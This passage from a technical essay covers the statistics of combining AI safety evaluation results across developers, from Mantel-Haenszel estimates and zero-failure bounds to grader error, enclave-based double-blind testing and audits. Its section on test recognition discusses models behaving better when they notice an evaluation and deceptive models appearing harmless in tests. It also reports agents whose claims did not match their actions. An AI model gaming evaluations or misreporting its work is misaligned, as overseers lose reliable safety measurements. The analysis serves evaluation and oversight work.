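| Public reference model | 2% | 6% |

Each developer's model has about half the reference model's odds of failure on the same items. The two models therefore appear about equally safe, and B's items are harder. With 1,000 independent trials per figure, the comparison between A and B could still be wrong by a factor of 2.4 in either direction, because there are only 120 failures in total.

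This calculation also assumes that an item that is harder for one model is harder by the same amount for the others. Ho and colleagues found exceptions, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. If the reference model were unusually weak against B's style of attack, B's items would look harder than they are, and B's model would look safer than it is. Using several reference models would help reveal this.

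Common items need a similar check. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares translated benchmarks. It uses the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages as anchors, then tests whether each remaining item is easier or harder than the anchors imply. Developers could use the same method to look for items that affect one company's models differently.

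### Averaging scores or adding counts

Developers might prefer to send finished scores, which the coordinator could average, weighting each by its number of trials. In *FLAM*, Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026) tested whether such averages match a central evaluation. They split image, tabular and solar power data among four participants, trained a shared model and calculated its performance both ways.

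Accuracy did not differ. The largest difference in weighted precision was 0.39, on an image task where each participant held a class of images that the others lacked. The largest difference in $R^2$, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model explains, was 0.26, on forecasts for four solar power stations.

Averaging accuracy across sites, weighted by the number of records, gives the correct pooled accuracy because the number of records is also accuracy's denominator. Precision is the share of flagged records that were correctly flagged, so its denominator is the number of flags. Suppose developers A and B each test a filter for harmful prompts on 1,000 prompts. In A's test, the filter flags 10 prompts, of which 9 are harmful. In B's, it flags 100, of which 30 are harmful. Averaging the precisions of 90% and 30%, weighted by the number of prompts, gives 60%, but only 39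 of the 110 flagged prompts (35%) were harmful.

Stricker and colleagues' solution is for participants to send the coordinator the counts needed to calculate the metric. The results then matched the central evaluation exactly. For $R^2$, participants must first calculate the overall mean, which takes an extra exchange. They could avoid this exchange by sending the number of records, the sum of the outcomes and the sum of the squared outcomes, as in linear regression.

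Adding the participants' counts exactly reproduces the pooled calculation, but the result describes a single model only if every participant evaluates the same fixed model. If developers evaluate different models, the result describes a mix of them.

Developers who want only a failure rate need to send two numbers, trials and failures, for each combination of model version, item type and safeguard setting. To assess a filter or a grader against trusted labels, they also need to send the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions of each kind. Stricker and colleagues warn that such counts reveal something about the participants' data and recommend combining them where possible. For example, the F1 score, which balances precision against the share of harmful prompts caught, needs only the sum of the two kinds of error, not a separate count of each.

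### A safeguard at two developers

Sending counts does not mean that the coordinator should always add them up. Suppose two developers test the same safeguard.

| | Trials with safeguard | Failures | Trials without | Failures | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 100 | 2 (2%) | 0.50 |
| Developer B | 100 | 20 (20%) | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 0.58 |
| Summed | 1,100 | 30 (2.7%) | 1,100 | 302 (27.5%) | 0.07 |

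The safeguard roughly halves the odds of failure at each developer, but the summed counts give an apparent reduction of 93%. As with the two hospitals that had different baseline risks, the summed comparison mostly measures the difference between the developers. A has low failure rates and ran most of its trials with the safeguard, while B has high rates and ran most of its without it.

The *Mantel-Haenszel estimate* avoids this by comparing trials only within a developer. For developer $k$, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the failures and successes with the safeguard, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the failures and successes without it, and $n_k$ the total number of trials. The estimate is

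$$\mathrm{OR}_{MH}=\frac{\sum_k a_kd_k/n_k}{\sum_k b_kc_k/n_k}=\frac{0.89+12.73}{1.80+21.82}=0.58 .$$

B contributes most of both sums because it had far more failures. The standard interval formula uses the same four counts and gives a range from 0.35 to 0.94.

This estimate needs one round of communication and works even when some cells are empty. If A had seen no failures without the safeguard, its own odds ratio would be infinite, but the combined estimate would be 0.63, without adding half a failure to every cell. The two sums in the estimate and the terms for its interval are also totals of values that each developer can compute from its own counts. With three or more developers, secure aggregation could therefore give the coordinator the exact estimate and interval without showing it any developer's counts.

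The method assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every developer. It also can't correct a poor comparison within one developer. If B used its most aggressive prompts mainly in trials without the safeguard, B's odds ratio of 0.58 would exaggerate the benefit. The simplest remedy is to run every prompt with and without the safeguard.

### Five results without a failure

Suppose five developers each run 2,000 independent trials and see no failures. The 95% upper bound for each model is the rate $p$ at which a clean result would have a 5% probability:

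$$(1-p)^{2000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx0.15\% .$$

For the 10,000 trials combined, the same calculation gives 0.03%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which would give each developer an upper limit of 0.18%. Its lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no failures. The participants should agree in advance on which convention to use.

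As in the earlier example of six developers, the pooled bound limits only the average of the models' failure rates, so an individual model's rate can exceed it. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, more than three times the bound, would show no failures in 2,000 trials 13.5% of the time, since $0.999^{2000}=0.135$.

Assurance about every model requires a looser bound than any single developer's, because each of the five 95% bounds could be wrong. For 95% confidence that all five hold at once, each needs a confidence level of 99%, which raises the bound to 0.23%. Pooling would tighten the bound for each model only if there were good reason to think the models fail at similar rates. The five zero counts can't provide that reason, because they contain even less information about variation between developers than five ordinary estimates do.

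Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write that "zero is not a rate". In their main example, they fine-tuned a small open model to write code that securely compares two secret tokens. In 2,000 runs, both the original and the fine-tuned version typically produced no insecure code, so they could not tell from the upper bounds whether the fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs in total to establish that it had.

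Some published safety evaluations report rates of zero. One study of scheming found no cases of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 0.11% on the rate. The documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reports a share of 0.0% on one measure. Readers can calculate a bound from such a percentage only if they also know the number of samples, so a joint evaluation should collect counts even when every rate is zero.

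ALE estimates a model's failure rate when failures are too rare for ordinary sampling to find any. It reverses and exaggerates the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities until failures become common. It then measures the altered model's failure rate and uses it to estimate the original model's rate. The method needs up to about 1,000 graded runs and can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

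ALE requires the full word probabilities from two versions of a model, which developers have for their own models. Each developer could privately calculate an estimate and its uncertainty, then send both for a meta-analysis. The meta-analysis could detect differences that would not show in five results of zero. But like direct sampling, ALE covers only the prompts in the test.

### Why shared prompts limit the gain

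The bounds above assume independent trials. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate a standard error when related questions give related results. If group $c$ contains $n_c$ trials and $f_c$ failures, the total number of trials is $N$ and the overall failure rate is $\hat p$, Miller's formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_c\left(f_c-n_c\hat p\right)^2 .$$

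This *clustered standard error* was about three times as large as the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions per passage, and nearly twice as large on a test that repeats each maths problem in many languages. A standard error three times as large means the test is about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

The coordinator cannot calculate the clustered standard error from the numbers of trials and failures alone. Suppose a developer runs 520 prompts, ten from each of 52 templates, and sees five failures. The clustered standard error is 0.41 percentage points if the failures come from five different templates, and 0.95 points if they all come from one. Expanding the square in the formula shows that the coordinator also needs the sums of $f_c^2$, $n_cf_c$ and $n_c^2$ over the groups, where $f_c$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of failures and trials in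 group $c$. A developer can therefore send five totals (trials, failures and these three sums) without describing its templates, provided no group of related prompts spans more than one developer.

When developers share prompts, each prompt forms a group of related trials that does extend across them. Suppose $K$ developers each run the same $n$ prompts once. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single result and $\rho$ the correlation between two models' results on the same prompt. Leaving aside differences between the models' overall rates, the variance of the average failure rate is

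$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{nK}\left[1+(K-1)\rho\right],$$

which approaches $\rho\sigma^2/n$ as more developers join. The table gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative, with 2,000 prompts per developer and a correlation of 0.3.

| Developers | Different prompts | Shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4,545 |
| 20 | 40,000 | 5,970 |
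| 100 | 200,000 | 6,515 |

With shared prompts, the total can never exceed 6,667, however many developers take part. Only more prompts would raise this limit.

The same principle applies to other things that participants share, such as a grader. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, split the variation in 350,000 judgments by AI graders into parts due to the model under test, the item, the grader and their combinations. When a single grader favours some models over others, adding more items does not reduce that part of the error. Pooling results from five developers that all use the same grader would not reduce it either.

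Sharing prompts also weakens the bound from results with no failures. Suppose one prompt in a thousand makes every model fail. Five developers who draw 10,000 different prompts in total have a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of drawing none of these. If they all use the same 2,000 prompts, that chance is 13.5% and the bound on the share of such prompts is 0.15%, both the same as for one developer alone.

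How much this matters depends on the estimand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents statistical models that estimate the difficulty of individual questions. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, explains that performance on the questions in a benchmark and performance on the wider population of similar questions need different margins of error. If developers only want the average failure rate on a fixed list of prompts, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. But a safety claim usually concerns prompts that nobody has tested.

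For comparing two models, shared prompts are an advantage. The difficulty of each prompt affects both models and largely cancels, so the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.3 across prompts, the variance of their estimated difference is 30% smaller when both are tested on the same prompts than on different ones. A joint programme could use a common set of prompts to compare and link the models, and private sets to widen coverage.

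The total failures of A and B are not enough for this more precise comparison. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the published accuracies of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. Only the totals were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. After a correction for the 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. With results for each question, some of these three gaps might have been significant.

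*Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a science of AI evaluation needs data on individual items. Developers could object that listing the prompts a model failed would reveal its weaknesses. To compare two models, they can disclose much less, because McNemar's test needs only the number of prompts that model A failed and model B passed, and the number that B failed and A passed. Neither developer can calculate these numbers alone, but a trusted auditor could, or the developers could calculate them together using a cryptographic protocol.

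### When developers need several rounds

Failure rates, clustered standard errors, the Mantel-Haenszel estimate and logistic regression on a table of counts all need only one round. Further rounds would not improve these results.

Iterative methods become useful when a regression model includes continuous predictors, such as conversation length or the amount of computation the AI model used. Newton's method then reproduces the pooled fit, typically in about six rounds. Sorting conversations into five length bands would often be adequate and would avoid those rounds. The iterative method is therefore worth using only if the exact shape of the relationship matters or the table of counts would have too many nearly empty cells.

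Models of item difficulty are a less obvious case. If each model runs each common item once, the log-likelihood of the Rasch model is

$$\ell=\sum_m a_mF_m+\sum_i d_iG_i-\sum_{m,i}\log\left(1+e^{a_m+d_i}\right),$$

where $F_m$ is the total number of failures by model $m$ and $G_i$ is the number of models that failed on item $i$. The results enter only through these totals, so one round is enough. Secure aggregation can supply $G_i$ without revealing which models failed on which item. With only five models, each $d_i$ rests on five results, and estimating thousands of them would bias the comparison between models. A conditional likelihood, like the one for many small hospitals, removes the item effects and requires only the same totals.

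More flexible models do need several rounds. In the *two-parameter model*, some items can distinguish safe AI models from unsafe ones more sharply than others, so the totals are no longer sufficient. In *Federated Item Response Models*, Zhou, Luo and Ji (2025) developed a federated version for school exams, with schools as sites. In each round, every school sends the first derivatives of its log-likelihood, and the coordinator updates the estimated difficulty of each question and the estimated average level of each school.

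One simulation had ten schools whose students all answered the same ten questions. The federated estimates were about as accurate as those from standard software on the pooled answers. When each school instead fitted its own model and the coordinator averaged the results, the mean squared errors with 50 students per school were often ten to a hundred times those of the federated estimates. Averaging was still worse with 300 students per school. This was partly because each school had placed the questions on its own scale. In another simulation, ignoring differences between schools distorted the estimates for the questions, which suggests that the model for a joint evaluation should include a separate term for each developer.

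A school has many students, whereas a developer may have only one or two models to test. With a single model, the sign of the derivative for an item's difficulty shows whether the model failed on that item. Developers would then need secure aggregation from the first round, because without it the derivatives would disclose their results for every item. They would also have too few models to estimate how sharply each item separates safe models from unsafe ones. With only a handful of developers, the data can probably support nothing more detailed than the Rasch model, which also removes the main reason for extra rounds.

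| Aim | What each developer contributes | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate by type of harm | Trials and failures for each type | 1 |
| Effect of a safeguard | Four counts, or its terms in the Mantel-Haenszel sums | 1 |
| Standard error with related prompts | Five totals | 1 |
| Model comparison allowing for item difficulty | Total failures, plus results for common items through secure aggregation | 1 |
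| Adjustment for continuous predictors | Score vector and information matrix | About 6 |
| Items that differ in how sharply they separate models | Derivatives for every item | Several |

### Finding out whether to combine data

Developers may want to check whether their data are compatible before they negotiate a joint analysis, but they would normally have to see each other's data to do so. In a theoretical paper, *Should We Combine Our Data?*, Haghifam, Patel and colleagues (2026) study how two parties could run this check under differential privacy. Each party holds labelled examples, and the protocol tests whether a single classification rule could fit both sets. A single rule might not fit both because the parties label similar cases differently, or because each holds data on a selected part of the population. For example, a screening clinic may hold data mostly on patients it did not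 refer, while a diagnostic centre holds data only on patients who were referred.

Suppose two developers score the severity of each response from 0 to 100. A counts scores of 40 or more as failures, while B's cutoff is 60. Between those cutoffs, A has 30 responses labelled as failures and B has 50 labelled as acceptable, both spread evenly over the range. The best single cutoff is 60, which misclassifies A's 30 responses. If a trusted coordinator published this error count with an epsilon of 1, the published figure would usually be within 3 of the true one, and the conflict between the two developers' cutoffs would be obvious.

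Without a trusted coordinator, the developers have to protect every message they exchange, which makes small conflicts harder to detect. Haghifam and colleagues proved that, with $m$ possible scores, the smallest number of conflicting labels a protocol can reliably detect is roughly proportional to $\log\log m/\varepsilon$ if the parties exchange several messages, and at least proportional to $\log m/\varepsilon$ if they don't. For a million possible scores, $\log m$ is about 14 and $\log\log m$ is about 2.6, so several rounds help with this check even when the later estimate needs only one. This minimum is higher for rules that combine many variables. It does not fall as the parties add data, although it becomes a smaller share of the records.

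The protocol accepts with at least 90% probability when one rule fits every label, and rejects with at least 90% probability when the number of conflicts reaches the detection limit. It guarantees nothing between those points, where real evaluation data would often fall because graders make occasional mistakes. Five developers would need ten pairwise tests. Each developer would take part in four, so with an epsilon of 1 per test, its total epsilon would be 4.

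Passing the test would show that the developers' labels are compatible, but their models could still have very different failure rates. To judge whether pooling adds enough information to justify the effort, the developers could look at how many distinct prompts each would contribute and how much precision they need, without seeing anyone's results. Developers who have not yet run their evaluations can avoid much of the problem of incompatible labels by agreeing on a definition of failure first, which would probably take less work than testing privately for conflicts afterwards.

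## Differences in measurement and incentives to misreport

Clinical networks agree on definitions long before they estimate anything. AI developers would have to do the same with fewer established standards, and each would benefit if its own model looked safe.

### What clinical networks settle first

Sites in the OHDSI network store their records in the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model, which has separate tables for people, visits, diagnoses, drugs and measurements. Each site translates its local codes into a standard vocabulary. An American hospital and a British general practice may record type 2 diabetes under different codes, but after translation the same query finds the patients at both.

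Researchers then write a rule for who counts as a patient, such as anyone with a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes after at least a year of earlier records. Before estimating an effect, they run *cohort diagnostics*, which show how many people the rule selects at each site by year, age and sex, which codes qualified them, and which related codes the rule misses. If new cases at one site double in the month it changes its coding system, the increase is probably due to the change in coding.

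The protocol also fixes the statistical model in advance, so that researchers cannot try several and report the most striking result. Databases with a common layout can still define the same term differently, as those in the study of COVID-19 hospital stays did with "admission".

### What varies between AI evaluations

A failure rate depends on how the developer ran the test as well as on the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats prompt formats, settings and the surrounding software as part of what an evaluation measures.

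| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A model may refuse one wording of a request and accept another |
| Tools | A model without web access or a way to run code cannot attempt some harmful tasks |
| Effort | More reasoning time or better instructions can bring out abilities that a quick test misses |
| Safeguards | A filter may block a response that the model would otherwise give |
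| Attempts | More attempts per item give the model more chances to fail |
| Grader | Graders draw the line between safe and unsafe responses in different places |
| Host | Companies that run the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can read |

The number of attempts per item can alone change a result tenfold. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts at every item. A developer that makes one attempt per item will report about 1%, while one that makes twelve and counts the item as failed if any attempt fails will report about 11%. But if the model always gives a harmful answer on 1% of the items and never on the rest, both will report 1%. A coordinator therefore cannot convert one figure into the other without knowing how failures are spread across items.

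Such differences occur even within one company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that counted a hacking task as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeded, but often allowed only one attempt on tasks about AI self-improvement. On multiple-choice biology questions, it used the consensus of 32 answers.

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have begun to write common rules through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to use the same graders and scoring criteria whenever they compare models. It allows more flexibility in prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. Sentinel can send identical code to every insurer, but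 identical prompts could put some AI models at a disadvantage. A joint protocol might instead standardize the effort spent on prompts, for example by limiting how many times each developer may revise them.

The guidance also tells evaluators to refine their prompts on some items and report results on others, and suggests holding back 20–30% of items for the final test. If a developer with 520 prompts did this when measuring a failure rate, it would report results on 104 to 156 of them. With no failures in 104 independent trials, the upper bound on the rate would be 2.8%, compared with 0.57% if there were no failures in all 520. However, the guidance is mainly for tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards or tests of how models tend to behave, and these would supply most of the failure rates in a joint estimate.

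### Joint testing by government institutes

Members of the network have also tested models together. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information that covered nine languages. Two AI agents attempted the tasks, two other models graded the attempts, and people then checked the grades. The organisers were more interested in testing their methods than in scoring the agents. The previous exercise had used only one grading model, so the organisers added a second for comparison, although its developer claimed support only for English. The people checking could see the models' grades, which may have made them more likely to agree.

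The institutes of Singapore and South Korea later examined whether the test environment affects the findings (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). They agreed on 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding an employee, and each built its own environment. In the Korean environment, the agent used a tool to ask a simulated user questions, while in the Singaporean one the agent and the user took turns. Running each task in both environments lets researchers separate the effect of the environment from that of the agent, which they cannot do if every developer tests only its own model in its own environment.

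None of the three agents the institutes tested completed every task correctly and safely. When researchers read the transcripts, they also found agents whose claims did not match their actions, simulated users that started acting as the agent, and automated graders that misinterpreted their input. A coordinator who received only failure counts would not have known about these problems.

The two exercises also defined failure differently. In the first, an agent that refused a harmless task failed. In the second, graders skipped safety questions about steps the agent never reached, such as whether an email contained a password when no email was sent. Suppose an agent refuses 40 of 100 harmless tasks and leaks information in 6 of the other 60. The first rule gives a failure rate of 46% and the second gives 10%. Baek and colleagues therefore also recorded how often graders skipped a question,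 and a joint evaluation should do the same.

### A common format for results

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format and repository for evaluation results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with information about models and benchmarks to show what each published result leaves out. For example, a headline score on a mathematics benchmark may come from a particular subset of 500 problems.

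They applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of a response. Developers' reports were less complete than outsiders'. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings and outsiders gave 17%. None of the 635 benchmark records linked to a plan registered in advance.

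Only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one party, so one party's score can rarely be checked against another's. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of scores, and in 94 of these groups the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so chance may explain some of these gaps.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the international network agree that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and that report templates help. They have not agreed on how flexible the templates should be. A joint estimate needs a strict template, because the coordinator adds up numbers without seeing the responses behind them.

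### Errors by the grader

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the sensitivity is $s$ and the specificity is $c$, the observed rate is

$$q=ps+(1-p)(1-c).$$

With a true failure rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the measured failure rate is $0.009+0.0198=0.0288$, or about 2.9%. In 10,000 responses, the grader flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 198 of the 9,900 safe responses, so more than two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. It still agrees with a perfect human grader on 97.9% of responses. Overall agreement, which Seah and colleagues used to assess their grading models, can therefore be high even when the measured failure rate is almost three times the true rate.

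If five developers with equally safe models use this grader for 10,000 trials each, the pooled estimate is again 2.9%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%. Pooling narrows the interval but does not bring the estimate closer to the true rate of 1%.

Differences between graders can also make equally safe models appear to differ. If one developer's grader has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99.5%, that developer observes a rate of 1.4%. Its model seems to fail half as often as the others, although all five are equally safe. A random-effects model would treat the gap as a real difference between developers.

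A shared grader avoids this but understates real differences. If a model truly fails 2% of the time, twice the rate of the other models, its observed rate is 3.8%, which is only 1.3 times their observed 2.9%. A shared grader can also make more mistakes on one company's models, as OpenAI found when its grader misread Claude's polite refusals.

If the coordinator knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can reverse the calculation:

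$$p=\frac{q-(1-c)}{s+c-1}=\frac{0.0288-0.02}{0.88}=0.01.$$

In practice, it has to estimate both. Suppose people check 500 safe responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged ten. The false alarm rate could then be from about 1% to nearly 4%, so the corrected failure rate could be from zero to 2.2%.

Having people read all 288 flagged responses and confirm the 90 real failures would be more efficient. The ten missed failures would remain among the 9,712 unflagged responses, and a random sample of 500 of those would have only about a 40% chance of including any of them. For rare failures, reviewers should concentrate on the flagged responses and add a smaller sample of the rest, although the network's guidance recommends checking a representative sample of grades. Each developer could then tell the coordinator how many responses it reviewed in each group and how many it confirmed as failures,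 without sending any transcripts.

### Models that recognise tests

Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in ordinary use, which could make every developer's failure rate too low. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, 2026) cites direct evidence that the most capable models can notice an evaluation and detect its purpose. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could appear harmless in tests and behave differently after release. Baek and colleagues saw agents behave as though they knew they were in a simulation, even though the tests used realistic tools and disguised file paths and web domains.

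Suppose a model fails 1% of the time in use but only 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Its observed failure rate is

$$0.8\times0.1\%+0.2\times1\%=0.28\%.$$

If five developers' models all behave this way, 50,000 trials give a 95% interval of about 0.23% to 0.33%. Adding developers would narrow the interval but leave the bias unchanged. Shared testing software could increase the bias if models learned to recognise the software's features.

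Developers could exclude trials in which the model mentions that it is being tested. If the model does so in half of the tests it recognises, the failure rate in the remaining trials is 0.4%, still less than half the true rate. The network asks evaluators to report such remarks but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* adds that competition may push developers towards models without readable reasoning, which would make even this check harder. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings.

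### The honesty assumption

Clinical protocols mostly rely on each site to run the agreed code on its real records and send the true result. This is usually reasonable, since a hospital gains little by changing its contribution to a drug's odds ratio. AI developers have more to gain from misreporting, because a low failure rate could help them win customers or satisfy a regulator. Secure aggregation would make a false count harder to notice, because the coordinator would see only the total.

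A developer can also mislead without falsifying any number. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which found that one developer privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and then published the best score.

Selecting the best result in this way can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants in 1,000 trials each, and all of them have a true failure rate of 1%. The best variant will typically have about four failures, or 0.4%. The 95% upper bound from four failures is 0.9%, which is below the true rate. When failures are rarer, the best variant may have none. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 13.5% chance of no failures in 2,000 trials, but the chance that at least one of 27 such variants has none is 98%.

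Developers could prevent this by registering the model version, the items and the number of trials before the test, and then reporting every registered run. Or they could use one set of items to choose a variant and a new set to estimate its failure rate. Either way, someone would still have to check that they had done so.

### What robust aggregation requires

*Robust aggregation* limits the influence of a few false reports on the combined estimate, for example by taking the median instead of the average. In the earlier example, five developers had 2, 0, 7, 1 and 4 failures in 1,000 trials each. If the developer with four failures mistakenly reported 900, the average would rise from 0.28% to 18.2%, while the median would stay at 0.2%.

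A dishonest developer is more likely to report too few failures than too many. If the developer with seven failures reports none, the average falls from 0.28% to 0.14% and the median from 0.2% to 0.1%. The median does no better than the average here because the false zero is no more extreme than the zero another developer reported honestly.

Robust methods generally require most participants to be honest and the honest participants' results to be similar. Those results often differ when developers test different models. Even when everyone is honest, the median gives no extra weight to an unusually high failure rate, which may be the most important safety finding. These methods also need each developer's individual report or a more complex cryptographic protocol, because a coordinator cannot calculate a median from a sum. Since a plausible false count can pass any of these checks, the coordinator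 needs evidence of how each developer produced its number.

### Double-blind evaluation step by step

In a double-blind evaluation, the developer cannot see the prompts and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. Trask and colleagues describe what they believe is the first such evaluation of one organisation's proprietary model on another's private prompts. The evaluation runs in a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinates the process.

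1. **Preparation.** The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and the evaluation code. Each can give the other a mock version so that their code will work together.
2. **Attestation.** One party starts the enclave. The chip signs a report containing a digital fingerprint of each layer of software. Both parties check that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the report is new and that the fingerprints match the software they expect.
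3. **Code approval.** Both parties upload their code and confidential files. They can hide parts of the code if a program confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out of the enclave. Nothing runs until both parties approve.
4. **Execution.** The enclave runs the model on the prompts.
5. **Release.** The enclave sends the agreed results to the parties chosen in advance, and then shuts down. These results can be limited to aggregates, such as a failure rate.

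OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two pilots with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the smaller models in Google's Gemini 2.5 family. In the first, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI companies, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

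In the first pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses, so the evaluator saw more than aggregates. For a joint estimate, a grader inside the enclave could reduce the output to a few counts, but then nobody could read the responses to find the grader's mistakes unless the parties agreed to release a sample.

### Overhead and limits

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article and the pilots did not test it. Coordination takes more time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, using the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of data. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Legal agreements and code review were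 still the main bottleneck in the 2026 pilots. Manual file reviews would similarly slow a federated analysis in Sentinel.

The 2026 paper also describes weaknesses in the pilots' security. Google could not run the model entirely on open-source components, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system to compare it with the one in the enclave.

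Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In these pilots, Google supplied the model, the cloud and the verification, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were testing more than they should need to under this design. The largest models pose a further problem because they need many connected chips, while the pilot used only one.

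### Which claims the process can verify

| Claim | What a double-blind evaluation establishes |
|---|---|
| The approved code ran on the submitted model and prompts | Verified, if the hardware and attestation are sound |
| The developer did not see the prompts | Verified, if no uninspected code can send them out |
| The published result is not the best of many | Verified only if the evaluator reports every run |
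| The tested model is the one customers use | Not verified |
| The grader judged the responses correctly | Not verified |
| The model would behave the same way in ordinary use | Not verified |

The process makes selective reporting harder because the evaluator knows how many runs took place. Even if the developer tested 27 variants in private, the evaluator's new prompts give an unbiased estimate for the chosen variant, as long as the developer chose it using other prompts. The estimate becomes biased if the developer can repeat the evaluation until it gets a good result and publish only that result.

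Attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave, not what runs on the developer's public servers. To link the two, the enclave could record a fingerprint of the tested weights, and the public service could run on similar hardware that reports a fingerprint of the weights it serves. Even then, customers might use the model with different instructions, tools or filters from those tested. The developer would also have to repeat the evaluation, or justify still relying on the old result, whenever it updated the model.

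### Auditors with deep access

An auditor inside the company could investigate some of the claims that an enclave cannot verify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine training processes, internal records and model internals, and interview staff. It defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, the top two are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would allow an auditor to rule out significant deception by the company.

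An auditor checking a joint estimate could compare the tested model with the deployed one, look for unreported runs and reread transcripts. Suppose the developer with seven failures in 1,000 trials reports none. An auditor who rereads 100 randomly chosen transcripts has a 52% chance of finding at least one of the seven, and would have to reread about 350 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the developer hands over every transcript unaltered and that the auditor recognises each failure.

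Outside evaluators have usually had far less access than this. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that many can only send prompts and read outputs, and have days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Outside evaluators' access is now expanding. In September, the heads of several developers committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model miss risks that arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good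 Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that they were given less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Secure hardware could eventually give auditors deeper access with less risk to trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would let evaluators study a model's internal calculations without seeing its weights. The hardware is ready, but the software for studying the model still has to be built and tested.

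### Why access is not enough

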